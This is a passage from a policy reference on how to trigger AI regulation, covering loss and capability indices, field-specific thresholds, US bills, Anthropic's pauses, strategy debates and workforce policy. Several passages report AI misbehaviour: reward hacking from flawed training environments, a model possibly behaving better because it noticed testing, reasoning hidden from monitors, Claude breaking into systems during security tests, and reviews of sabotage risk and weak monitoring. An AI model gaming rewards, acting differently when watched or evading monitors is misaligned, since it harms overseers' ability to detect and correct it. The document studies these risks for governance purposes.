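| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have held back GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Raising the limit to 0.903 would catch o3 but still let through o1, which also beats GPT-4.5. Loss therefore doesn't rank these four models by ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

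These models date from a period when pretraining had nearly stopped improving, but the 2026 figures that 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's charts show a different pattern. They include both measurements for seven Anthropic models since June, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss also has the higher index score. Some of this agreement is automatic because both measures improve with time, but loss would still have been a fair guide to Anthropic's models this year. A binding limit could make loss a less reliable guide, because developers would put their effort into the stage that the limit doesn't cover, and the pattern of 2024 and 2025 would return.

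Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate the measure. They could change how training winds down in its last steps or add a second training objective, which would raise the loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers wouldn't lose sales. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a change of training objective was cheating or ordinary research.

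A combined index is harder to lower, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, but it is still easier to change than a count of operations. Anthropic measured Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions, so the scores of 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 are not strictly comparable.

The objection that matters most for safety is that a cap on pretraining could push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the way one of them rewards a model can teach it to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan supports this with four models that went through the later training stage together. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the scores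 improved as the pretrained model got stronger:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison has a larger gap, because it varies the strength of the pretrained model, while the objection is about heavier reinforcement learning. A direct test would bring two models to the same ability, one mainly through pretraining and the other mainly through reinforcement learning, and compare how they behave.

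Stronger pretraining can be dangerous because it makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of it. Kaplan replies that the models used for monitoring will improve too.

Larsen and colleagues accept that the proposal is incomplete and open to gaming, but would adopt it anyway. They think the benefit of having a real standard most likely outweighs the risk of crowding out better rules, because the standard could later cover advances outside pretraining. Their main worry is overhang, the stock of unused improvements that builds up while a limit holds. If companies kept finding better algorithms without using them, a company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the algorithms, could catch up very fast. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research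 on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

Larsen and colleagues disagree with Kaplan mainly about how easily companies can replace pretraining with reinforcement learning. If companies can do it easily, the cap causes little delay and may make models less safe. If reinforcement learning soon stops producing gains without a better pretrained model, the cap works. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to build a superhuman AI researcher, which is closer to Kaplan's view than their conclusion suggests.

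### The mix Kaplan prefers

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the combined index after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research people still direct. Independent evaluators with employee-level access would check the figures, including those for unreleased models.

The combined index is imprecise. It uses item response theory, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can get a score without taking every test, as the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. The trade-off is that scores are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's strongest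 internal model and its best released one. Anthropic's version of the index uses more tests and may be more precise, but a company whose model scored a point over the limit would still have good grounds to dispute the result.

A rule that uses several measures also has to specify how they combine. If crossing any one threshold triggers the duties, the rule is hard to evade but often produces false alarms. If a model has to cross all of them, a laboratory can avoid the duties by keeping a single measure from crossing its threshold, and loss would probably be the easiest.

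### Separate limits for separate fields

AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly name dangerous abilities in advance and attach safeguards to each, rather than relying on a single number. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has long had separate thresholds for weapons and for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress.

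Legislators have adopted this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish such frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says they are part of the basis for SB 53, RAISE and the EU's AI Act. So a measure of the whole model often determines which developers must have a framework, and the framework contains the limits for each field.

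Field limits let a company match the safeguard to the danger. If a model becomes able to help amateurs make a pathogen, the company can block those requests without restricting its accounting customers. Field limits also suit models with uneven abilities, since a model may be dangerous in one field long before its average ability across fields is remarkable.

Testing each field takes time, however. In one method described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success. If 10% succeed without help, the researchers would need about 120 participants for that field to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Anthropic's charts show new internal models in August, September and November, so a careful trial of one could easily finish after its successor arrived.

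The lists can also omit a field. OpenAI's framework has no category for mathematics, and an advance in number theory that weakened encryption would fit poorly under cybersecurity, which people usually test by having models break into computers.

Crossing a threshold also does not necessarily trigger a pause. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that unconditional promise. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), consists largely of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. A company can keep to such a policy more easily while its competitors carry on, but a regulator has less to enforce.

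### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law yet regulates frontier models as such. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but the three proposals apply to different things.

| Proposal | What it attaches to | What it would require or allow |
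|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | The developer's handling of risk | Evaluation and reporting, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The release of an advanced model | Approval beforehand |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The company while it builds, and harm its models do | Government evaluators inside the company, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

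The FRONTIER Act has changed most. It grew out of a draft that would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The version introduced in July would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, so California could keep its own trigger.

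A rule that takes effect at release, like the MONITOR Act's approval, comes late for some of the gravest risks. Anthropic is using its strongest model internally without having released it, and an unreleased model produced the Riemann proof. AI could speed up AI research without enough human control while the public version is months behind. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, could see this happening.

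Compliance with the draft's limit on the speed of progress would be hard to measure. Anthropic's best internal score rose by 10.5 points between August and November, or about 3.5 a month. The uncertainty interval is nearly seven points wide, so officials could hardly tell a fast month from a slow one. They could measure a full year's growth more confidently, but only after it had happened. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations when Congress votes would need about 7 × 10^24 by then, so the bill should include a way to revise any compute figure it sets.

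The liability clause needs no threshold. It would apply to the models that broke into real companies' systems during tests last summer, whatever their loss or index score. But it takes effect only after the damage is done, so it is a poor defence against harm that no company could pay for.

### Stopping without a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. It reports that in the meantime Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its models' security and alignment, though no incident prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

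None of these steps depends on a published number. The training delay ends when Anthropic judges that it has met a higher standard, and the release pause ends when it is satisfied with its filters. This lets the company use everything it knows, including things no index measures, but outsiders can't check whether it stopped at the right moment or restarted too soon.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the pause, so Anthropic can make up much of the time, and other companies have not stopped. Lifland thinks keeping the risk very small would take years of slowdown and an agreement with China. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*,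 argues that Anthropic is giving up more than the length of the pause suggests, because it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

The 14-day wait comes closest to a rule that a government could copy, because it has a clear start and a fixed length. If it had applied to the three internal models since August, it would have kept each out of capabilities research for two weeks while staff kept using its predecessor. That is a small burden on a company, and it gives evaluators time with the model before staff use it to help build the next one.

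### What each kind of rule catches

| Risk | Whole-model trigger | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company's unreleased model speeds up its own AI research | Catches it, if the rule covers internal use | Misses it, since nobody applies for a permit |
| A criminal uses a general model to break into networks | Can require safeguards before release | Misses the criminal |
| AI weakens encryption, which no list foresaw | Can catch it, if the model is above the limit | Misses it until someone adds an entry |
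| A small specialised model designs toxins | Misses it | Catches it only where someone controls the materials |
| A modest model ranks job applicants unfairly | Misses it | Catches it |
| A driverless car enters closed construction zones | Misses it | Catches it |

Rules triggered by a measure of the whole model work best when the danger comes from the model's capabilities, especially before release, when use-based rules don't yet apply. They are nearly useless against harm from a model's weaknesses. There is no reason to expect a driving system's training compute to reflect its failures in construction zones, and a hospital can harm patients with an old model far below every limit. Complying with a whole-model rule should therefore not exempt a developer from rules on driving, hiring or medicine.

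Rules aimed at developers are also blunter, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, because they affect everything people do with the model. Suspending a model to stop hackers would also take it away from a hospital that uses it to find flaws in its own software. The trigger is therefore safest when the consequences of crossing it are mild. If a false alarm means only a few weeks of testing for the developer, officials can set the limit low and tolerate many mistakes. A ban would make every mistake serious and give companies much more reason to manipulate the measurement. Compute and loss are accurate enough for deciding which developers to inspect, but not for deciding on their own which models to ban.

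A rule can also set different limits on the same measure for different fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the limit to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower limit would have covered some specialised biology models that a general threshold misses, but only because the order's drafters had considered biology in advance.

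## Arguments about strategy when capabilities arrive out of order

President Biden's order gave biology its own limit because its drafters expected AI to become dangerous there early. A long-term strategy needs many such guesses about which abilities will come first and how long the others will take. Writers on AI strategy disagree about how much governments should rely on these guesses.

### AI as a normal technology

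The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal. Both transformed societies but remained tools under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a separate, superintelligent species, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

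"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and adoption, the decision to use a product. Each has its own speed limit, and the economy changes only as use spreads. The paper therefore expects the transformation to take decades, even if AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025. In the world it describes, a growing share of people's work consists of controlling AI.

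Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty and to prepare for catastrophes mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. They oppose drastic measures that assume AI will be hard to control. For example, confining powerful AI to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and it would do the most harm if AI turned out to be normal.

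The economic data of 2026 mostly fit the forecast of slow diffusion. A quarter of American businesses use AI, and most of those have not reorganised their work around it. But some harms don't depend on adoption. AI research weakened some of the encryption that hospitals use, whether or not they had bought any AI. Slow diffusion also gives little protection inside AI companies, which invent the methods and are among the first to use them.

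Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by proposing to analyse highly consequential tasks separately from ordinary ones. Replacing encryption is also a resilience measure. Their answer is weaker for automated AI research, where outsiders have little to make resilient. In that case, the two rely on rejecting a sudden takeoff. They present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Half of all outcomes are faster than the median, and although many may be only slightly faster, a government still needs a plan for the much faster ones.

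### Pushing defences ahead

Toner compares the arrival of AI to a box of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. The temperature will predictably even out in the end, but until then hot and cold currents swirl through the box, and what happens to any one molecule depends on them. She likewise expects the order in which abilities arrive to affect who gains power, who feels threatened and who can manage the situation. The encryption discoveries fit this view, since a few companies and the NSA knew of the weakness months before the public did.

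She also expects organisations that can change their processes quickly to have an advantage, especially new ones without old habits. American surveys don't yet show this, since large firms use AI more than small ones. But using AI isn't the same as reorganising around it, so the surveys are a weak test of her claim.

Her main recommendation is to push forward now on uses of AI that protect people, such as AI safety research and defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons. If AI improved evenly, it might make sense to wait for better systems before putting much effort into these. If it improves unevenly, she argues, people should start early so that these uses become strengths of AI rather than weak spots.

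Suppose a programme to secure hospital software would take four years at today's pace, and that AI doubles the pace a year from now. A government that starts now and adopts the AI when it arrives finishes in two and a half years, while one that waits for the AI finishes in three. If AI never becomes good at this work, the early starter finishes in four years, and a government that waits two years before giving up on AI finishes in six. Waiting never saves time in this example. It saves the money that the early starter spends doing a quarter of the work the slow way, but that saving is usually not worth the delay when hospitals are under attack.

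By Toner's own account, AI is uneven because it improves fastest where success is easy to check. This creates a harder problem for her, because nobody has an easy way to check whether a model is safe. Funding might therefore fail to make AI good at safety research. Success in cyber defence is easier to check, but a model that is good at finding flaws can help attackers exploit them as well as help defenders fix them.

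Funders could respond by paying for ways to check AI's work. The proof language Lean provided one for mathematics, which is now one of AI's strongest fields. Developers' spending on specialised training data also suggests that money can influence which fields improve first. But if a single underlying ability drives progress everywhere, governments can change the order much less than Toner hopes. She calls her recommendations tentative.

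### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend generously on being able to write good ones later. They assume that AI could bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what its abilities, benefits and risks will be. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

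Winter and Bullock draw different lessons from past technologies for people who want less regulation and people who want more. Hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, so a libertarian who expects AI to be comparably powerful should accept some rules. For people who want more regulation, the lesson comes from the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to get ahead of digital home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock therefore propose hiring experts, giving regulators flexible legal powers and making sure regulators get information from companies. Taxpayers would pay for nearly all of this, and it would hardly affect developers.

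The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock think a measure can be worth the money even if it has a 95% chance of being useless, because so much depends on the outcome. Suppose a good transition is worth $100 trillion, and a measure has a 5% chance of making one more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point. The measure is then worth $500 million. But this reasoning justifies almost any measure, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. Governments can borrow money more easily than they can find people able to test a leading model, and AI companies want to hire the same people. A ministry with thirty such experts must still choose between having them test models and having them build defences, which Toner would prefer.

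Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, and the time for preparation may be running out. In June Amodei wrote that policy was at least a year behind the technology. He thought biological risks might soon follow the risks to computer security, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come shortly after. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation stops being enough once dire risks appear. Uneven capability makes this easier to manage, because a government can act in one field and keep preparing in others, much as American agencies did when they sped up the replacement of encryption. Automated AI research is again the exception, since it could raise abilities in many fields together.

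### Planning when experts disagree

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, from late 2025, that people who discuss AI policy mean different things by the same words. Some are thinking of very good chatbots, while others are thinking of systems that could do all mental work without help. He thought existing law could mostly handle the chatbots, but that the later systems might require a country to rethink nearly all its institutions. He guessed that these systems would arrive between 2029 and 2035. Unlike the models of 2025, they would be able to act sensibly over long periods and learn from experience.

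Ball wants much more confidence in a forecast before basing a costly law on it than before basing his own decisions on it, because laws are hard to change. He opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, partly because he did not think models could reason well enough to pose catastrophic risks soon. But he said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 persuaded him that they had, and he later supported SB 53. In the meantime he favours "no regrets" measures, which are useful whatever happens.

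Ball's method has the advantage of naming the evidence in advance, which few people in this debate do, but it is slow. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost 16 months later. A reader of Ball's essay also objects that inaction during a critical period, like action, commits a country to a path. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser, so a legislature that waits may have better evidence but pass a worse law. Lawmakers could avoid this by passing the law early and having its duties begin only when a named ability appears, although they might name the wrong ability.

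Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, considers what happens if progress stalls and then jumps. During a lull, politicians relax and stop believing the people who warned them. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more organisations come to depend on AI. When progress resumes, developers have far more computing power, and new abilities reach people through software they already have. He gives the example that if language models had arrived when computing was a hundred times cheaper, there would have been much less time to study their risks.

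AI as a whole has not stalled since then, but his argument applies well to single fields, where AI can perform poorly for a long time and then improve abruptly, as it did on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. An office that tracked only average performance would have had little warning of such a jump.

Leicht proposes giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, instead of relying on forecasts. But his own reasoning suggests that politicians who relax during a lull may cut the regulator's budget as readily as they drop a bill. A budget fixed for several years would help. In a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he argues that the greatest danger lies between the widespread use of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence. Because AI may reach human level in law years before it does in logistics, nobody will be able to say exactly when that period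 begins.

### Does unevenness make AI safer?

Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven system may be a specialist that lacks the breadth to carry out a complicated plan and needs people to fill its gaps. But they also argue that it may have the "Golem Problem", named after the clay figure of Jewish legend that obeys orders without common sense, in which a system that is extremely capable in a narrow field pursues its objective without foreseeing the consequences.

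Claude's break-ins during security tests show that the golem is more than a thought experiment. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. Uneven systems can therefore do harm by mistake, and the people in charge may learn of it late.

The specialist argument has more force against deliberate, complicated harm. Suppose an attack needs five skills, and that a model working alone succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is

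0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 3%

The same multiplication gives the other cases:

| Change | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| The model's four strong skills improve to 99% | 5% |
| The weak skill improves to 90% | 59% |
| A person does the weak step and succeeds 80% of the time | 52% |

A model's weak skill limits the danger until that skill improves. Improving the weak skill multiplies the danger about eighteenfold, while improving the strong ones hardly changes it. This protects less against misuse, because a criminal who can supply the missing skill gets most of the benefit of a model with no weak spot, as the last row shows. Uneven capabilities therefore reduce the risk from AI acting alone more than the risk from people misusing it.

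The same reasoning supports some of the current confidence about advanced models. Anthropic publishes reports on the chance that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because its safeguards or training had made them safe.

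The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

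A safety assurance that depends on a model lacking some capability no longer holds once the model has it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the risk from earlier models low partly because their capabilities were limited, and METR has since had to check whether that reason still holds for far stronger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

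In METR's June tests, one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved (METR 2026). But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The 38 hard tasks in the tests were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR also based this judgment on other evidence.

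Better tests would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only better at safety tests. She thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

A company that bases an argument on its model's weaknesses should name them, test each new model for them before staff use it widely, and have a safeguard ready for when one disappears. For Mythos 5, these weaknesses would include misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. If a successor did neither, the company would need a new argument, even if the model's average score had barely changed.

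### Planning for work by group

Unevenness also affects how governments prepare for lost jobs. Because the effects will be "uneven, not uniform", Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention. Brookings notes elsewhere that region matters too, because occupations cluster. In the United States, for example, technology jobs are concentrated in California and the Northeast, and factory jobs are more common in the South.

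Governments can also target support at the workers least able to change jobs. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) studied the 37.1 million American workers most exposed to AI. About 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers could, on average, handle a job change well. Another 6.1 million could not, because of low savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of local jobs. They are mostly clerical and administrative workers, and 86% of them are women. Splitting $10 billion among all 37.1 million would give each worker about $270, while splitting it among the 6.1 million would give each about $1,640.

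These estimates are based on exposure, which overstates how much clerical workers use AI, so their jobs may change later than the scores suggest. That weakens the case for paying them now but strengthens the case for using the delay to help them prepare, because older workers with little savings need more time.

In June Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorted the many American proposals into four kinds, which need different amounts of foresight:

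| Kind | Aim | Example | What officials need to know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Buy time by limiting automation | Illinois bars AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals | Which jobs are at risk, and where people do better |
| Steers | Move workers and employers toward safer choices | Recruiting people into skilled nursing and the building trades | Which of AI's weak spots will last |
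| Buffers | Soften the loss of income | More generous unemployment insurance | Very little, since losing a job is what qualifies someone |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work | A shorter working week or a public wealth fund | Roughly how much work AI will do overall |

Steers are the riskiest to get wrong. Someone who spends four years training as a nurse is relying on AI and robots staying poor at hands-on care, and Brookings itself warns that such careers are not "future-proof". The current nursing shortage reduces the risk, because the training pays off even if AI improves somewhat faster than expected. Brookings classes retraining as a buffer, but it depends on the same forecast about which jobs will last. The United States also spends little on retraining and gets poor results.

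Unemployment insurance reaches people who lose jobs in any occupation, but only after the loss, and it does not find them new work. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests combining frequent data with plans for a rapid response, since nobody knows where or when the effects will appear. A state could, for instance, lengthen benefits automatically when claims from one occupation in one region rise far above their usual level. This rule would help laid-off call-centre workers in a town even if nobody had predicted the layoffs.

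### One choice in three futures

The following example and its numbers are invented for this reference. A government must choose use-based rules, a whole-model trigger or both. It does not know whether AI's weak spots will persist, disappear one by one or disappear all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is closest to the first possibility, Toner's to the second, and the forecasts of people who expect AI to automate its own research to the third.

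Suppose AI could become strong enough within five years to need new safeguards in up to ten fields. A sector regulator takes 18 months to write and enforce a rule for its field. Under a whole-model trigger, an inspection office tests leading models and can order a temporary safeguard in two months, one field at a time. If fields come to need safeguards at a steady pace, the average number without one is the time each field waits divided by the time between one field and the next.

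| Future | Fields that need a safeguard | Unprotected under use-based rules alone | Unprotected with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spots persist | 2, one every 30 months | 0.6 on average | 0.07 on average |
| Weak spots close one by one | 10, one every 6 months | 3 on average | 0.3 on average |
| Weak spots close at once | 10 in the same month | 10 for 18 months | 10 at first, and the last one for 20 months |

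These figures cover harm from what AI does well but leave out harm from its mistakes. A whole-model trigger misses that harm, which is greatest where AI remains weak.

| Policy | Weak spots persist | Close one by one | Close at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based rules alone | Works well | Fails badly, with about three dangerous fields always uncovered | Fails badly, with all ten uncovered for 18 months |
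| Whole-model trigger alone | Fails badly, because nobody checks ordinary mistakes | Handles new strengths and misses the mistakes that remain | Fails badly unless officials can restrict a whole model |
| Both | Works, though most inspections find little | Works best | Fails badly unless officials can restrict a whole model |

Having both the inspection office and the sector regulators is the only choice that avoids a bad failure in the first two futures. In the third it helps little, because the inspection office would have covered nine fields by the time the sector regulators finished all ten, and for most of those 18 months several fields would have had no protection. A single order withholding the whole model would protect those fields at the same time. It would also take the model away from hospitals and everyone else who was using it safely, so a sensible law would reserve it for strong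 evidence of danger in several fields. Even then, the protection would last only months, until downloadable models caught up.

A real trigger would miss some fields. If it missed one in three, the average with both kinds of rule would rise from 0.3 to about 1.2 in the one-by-one future, still well below three. With the trigger alone, nobody would cover the missed fields, and about three would be unprotected after five years.

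The choice depends most on how long a sector regulator takes to act. If it needed six months instead of 18, use-based rules alone would leave one field uncovered on average in the one-by-one future, and the trigger would add much less. California could restrict Waymo within days because a permit already existed, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI are taking years to take effect. A legislature could shorten the wait by letting regulators add a use to their lists without a new law, the sort of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend. That change would not help with a company's unreleased models, which no sector regulator sees.
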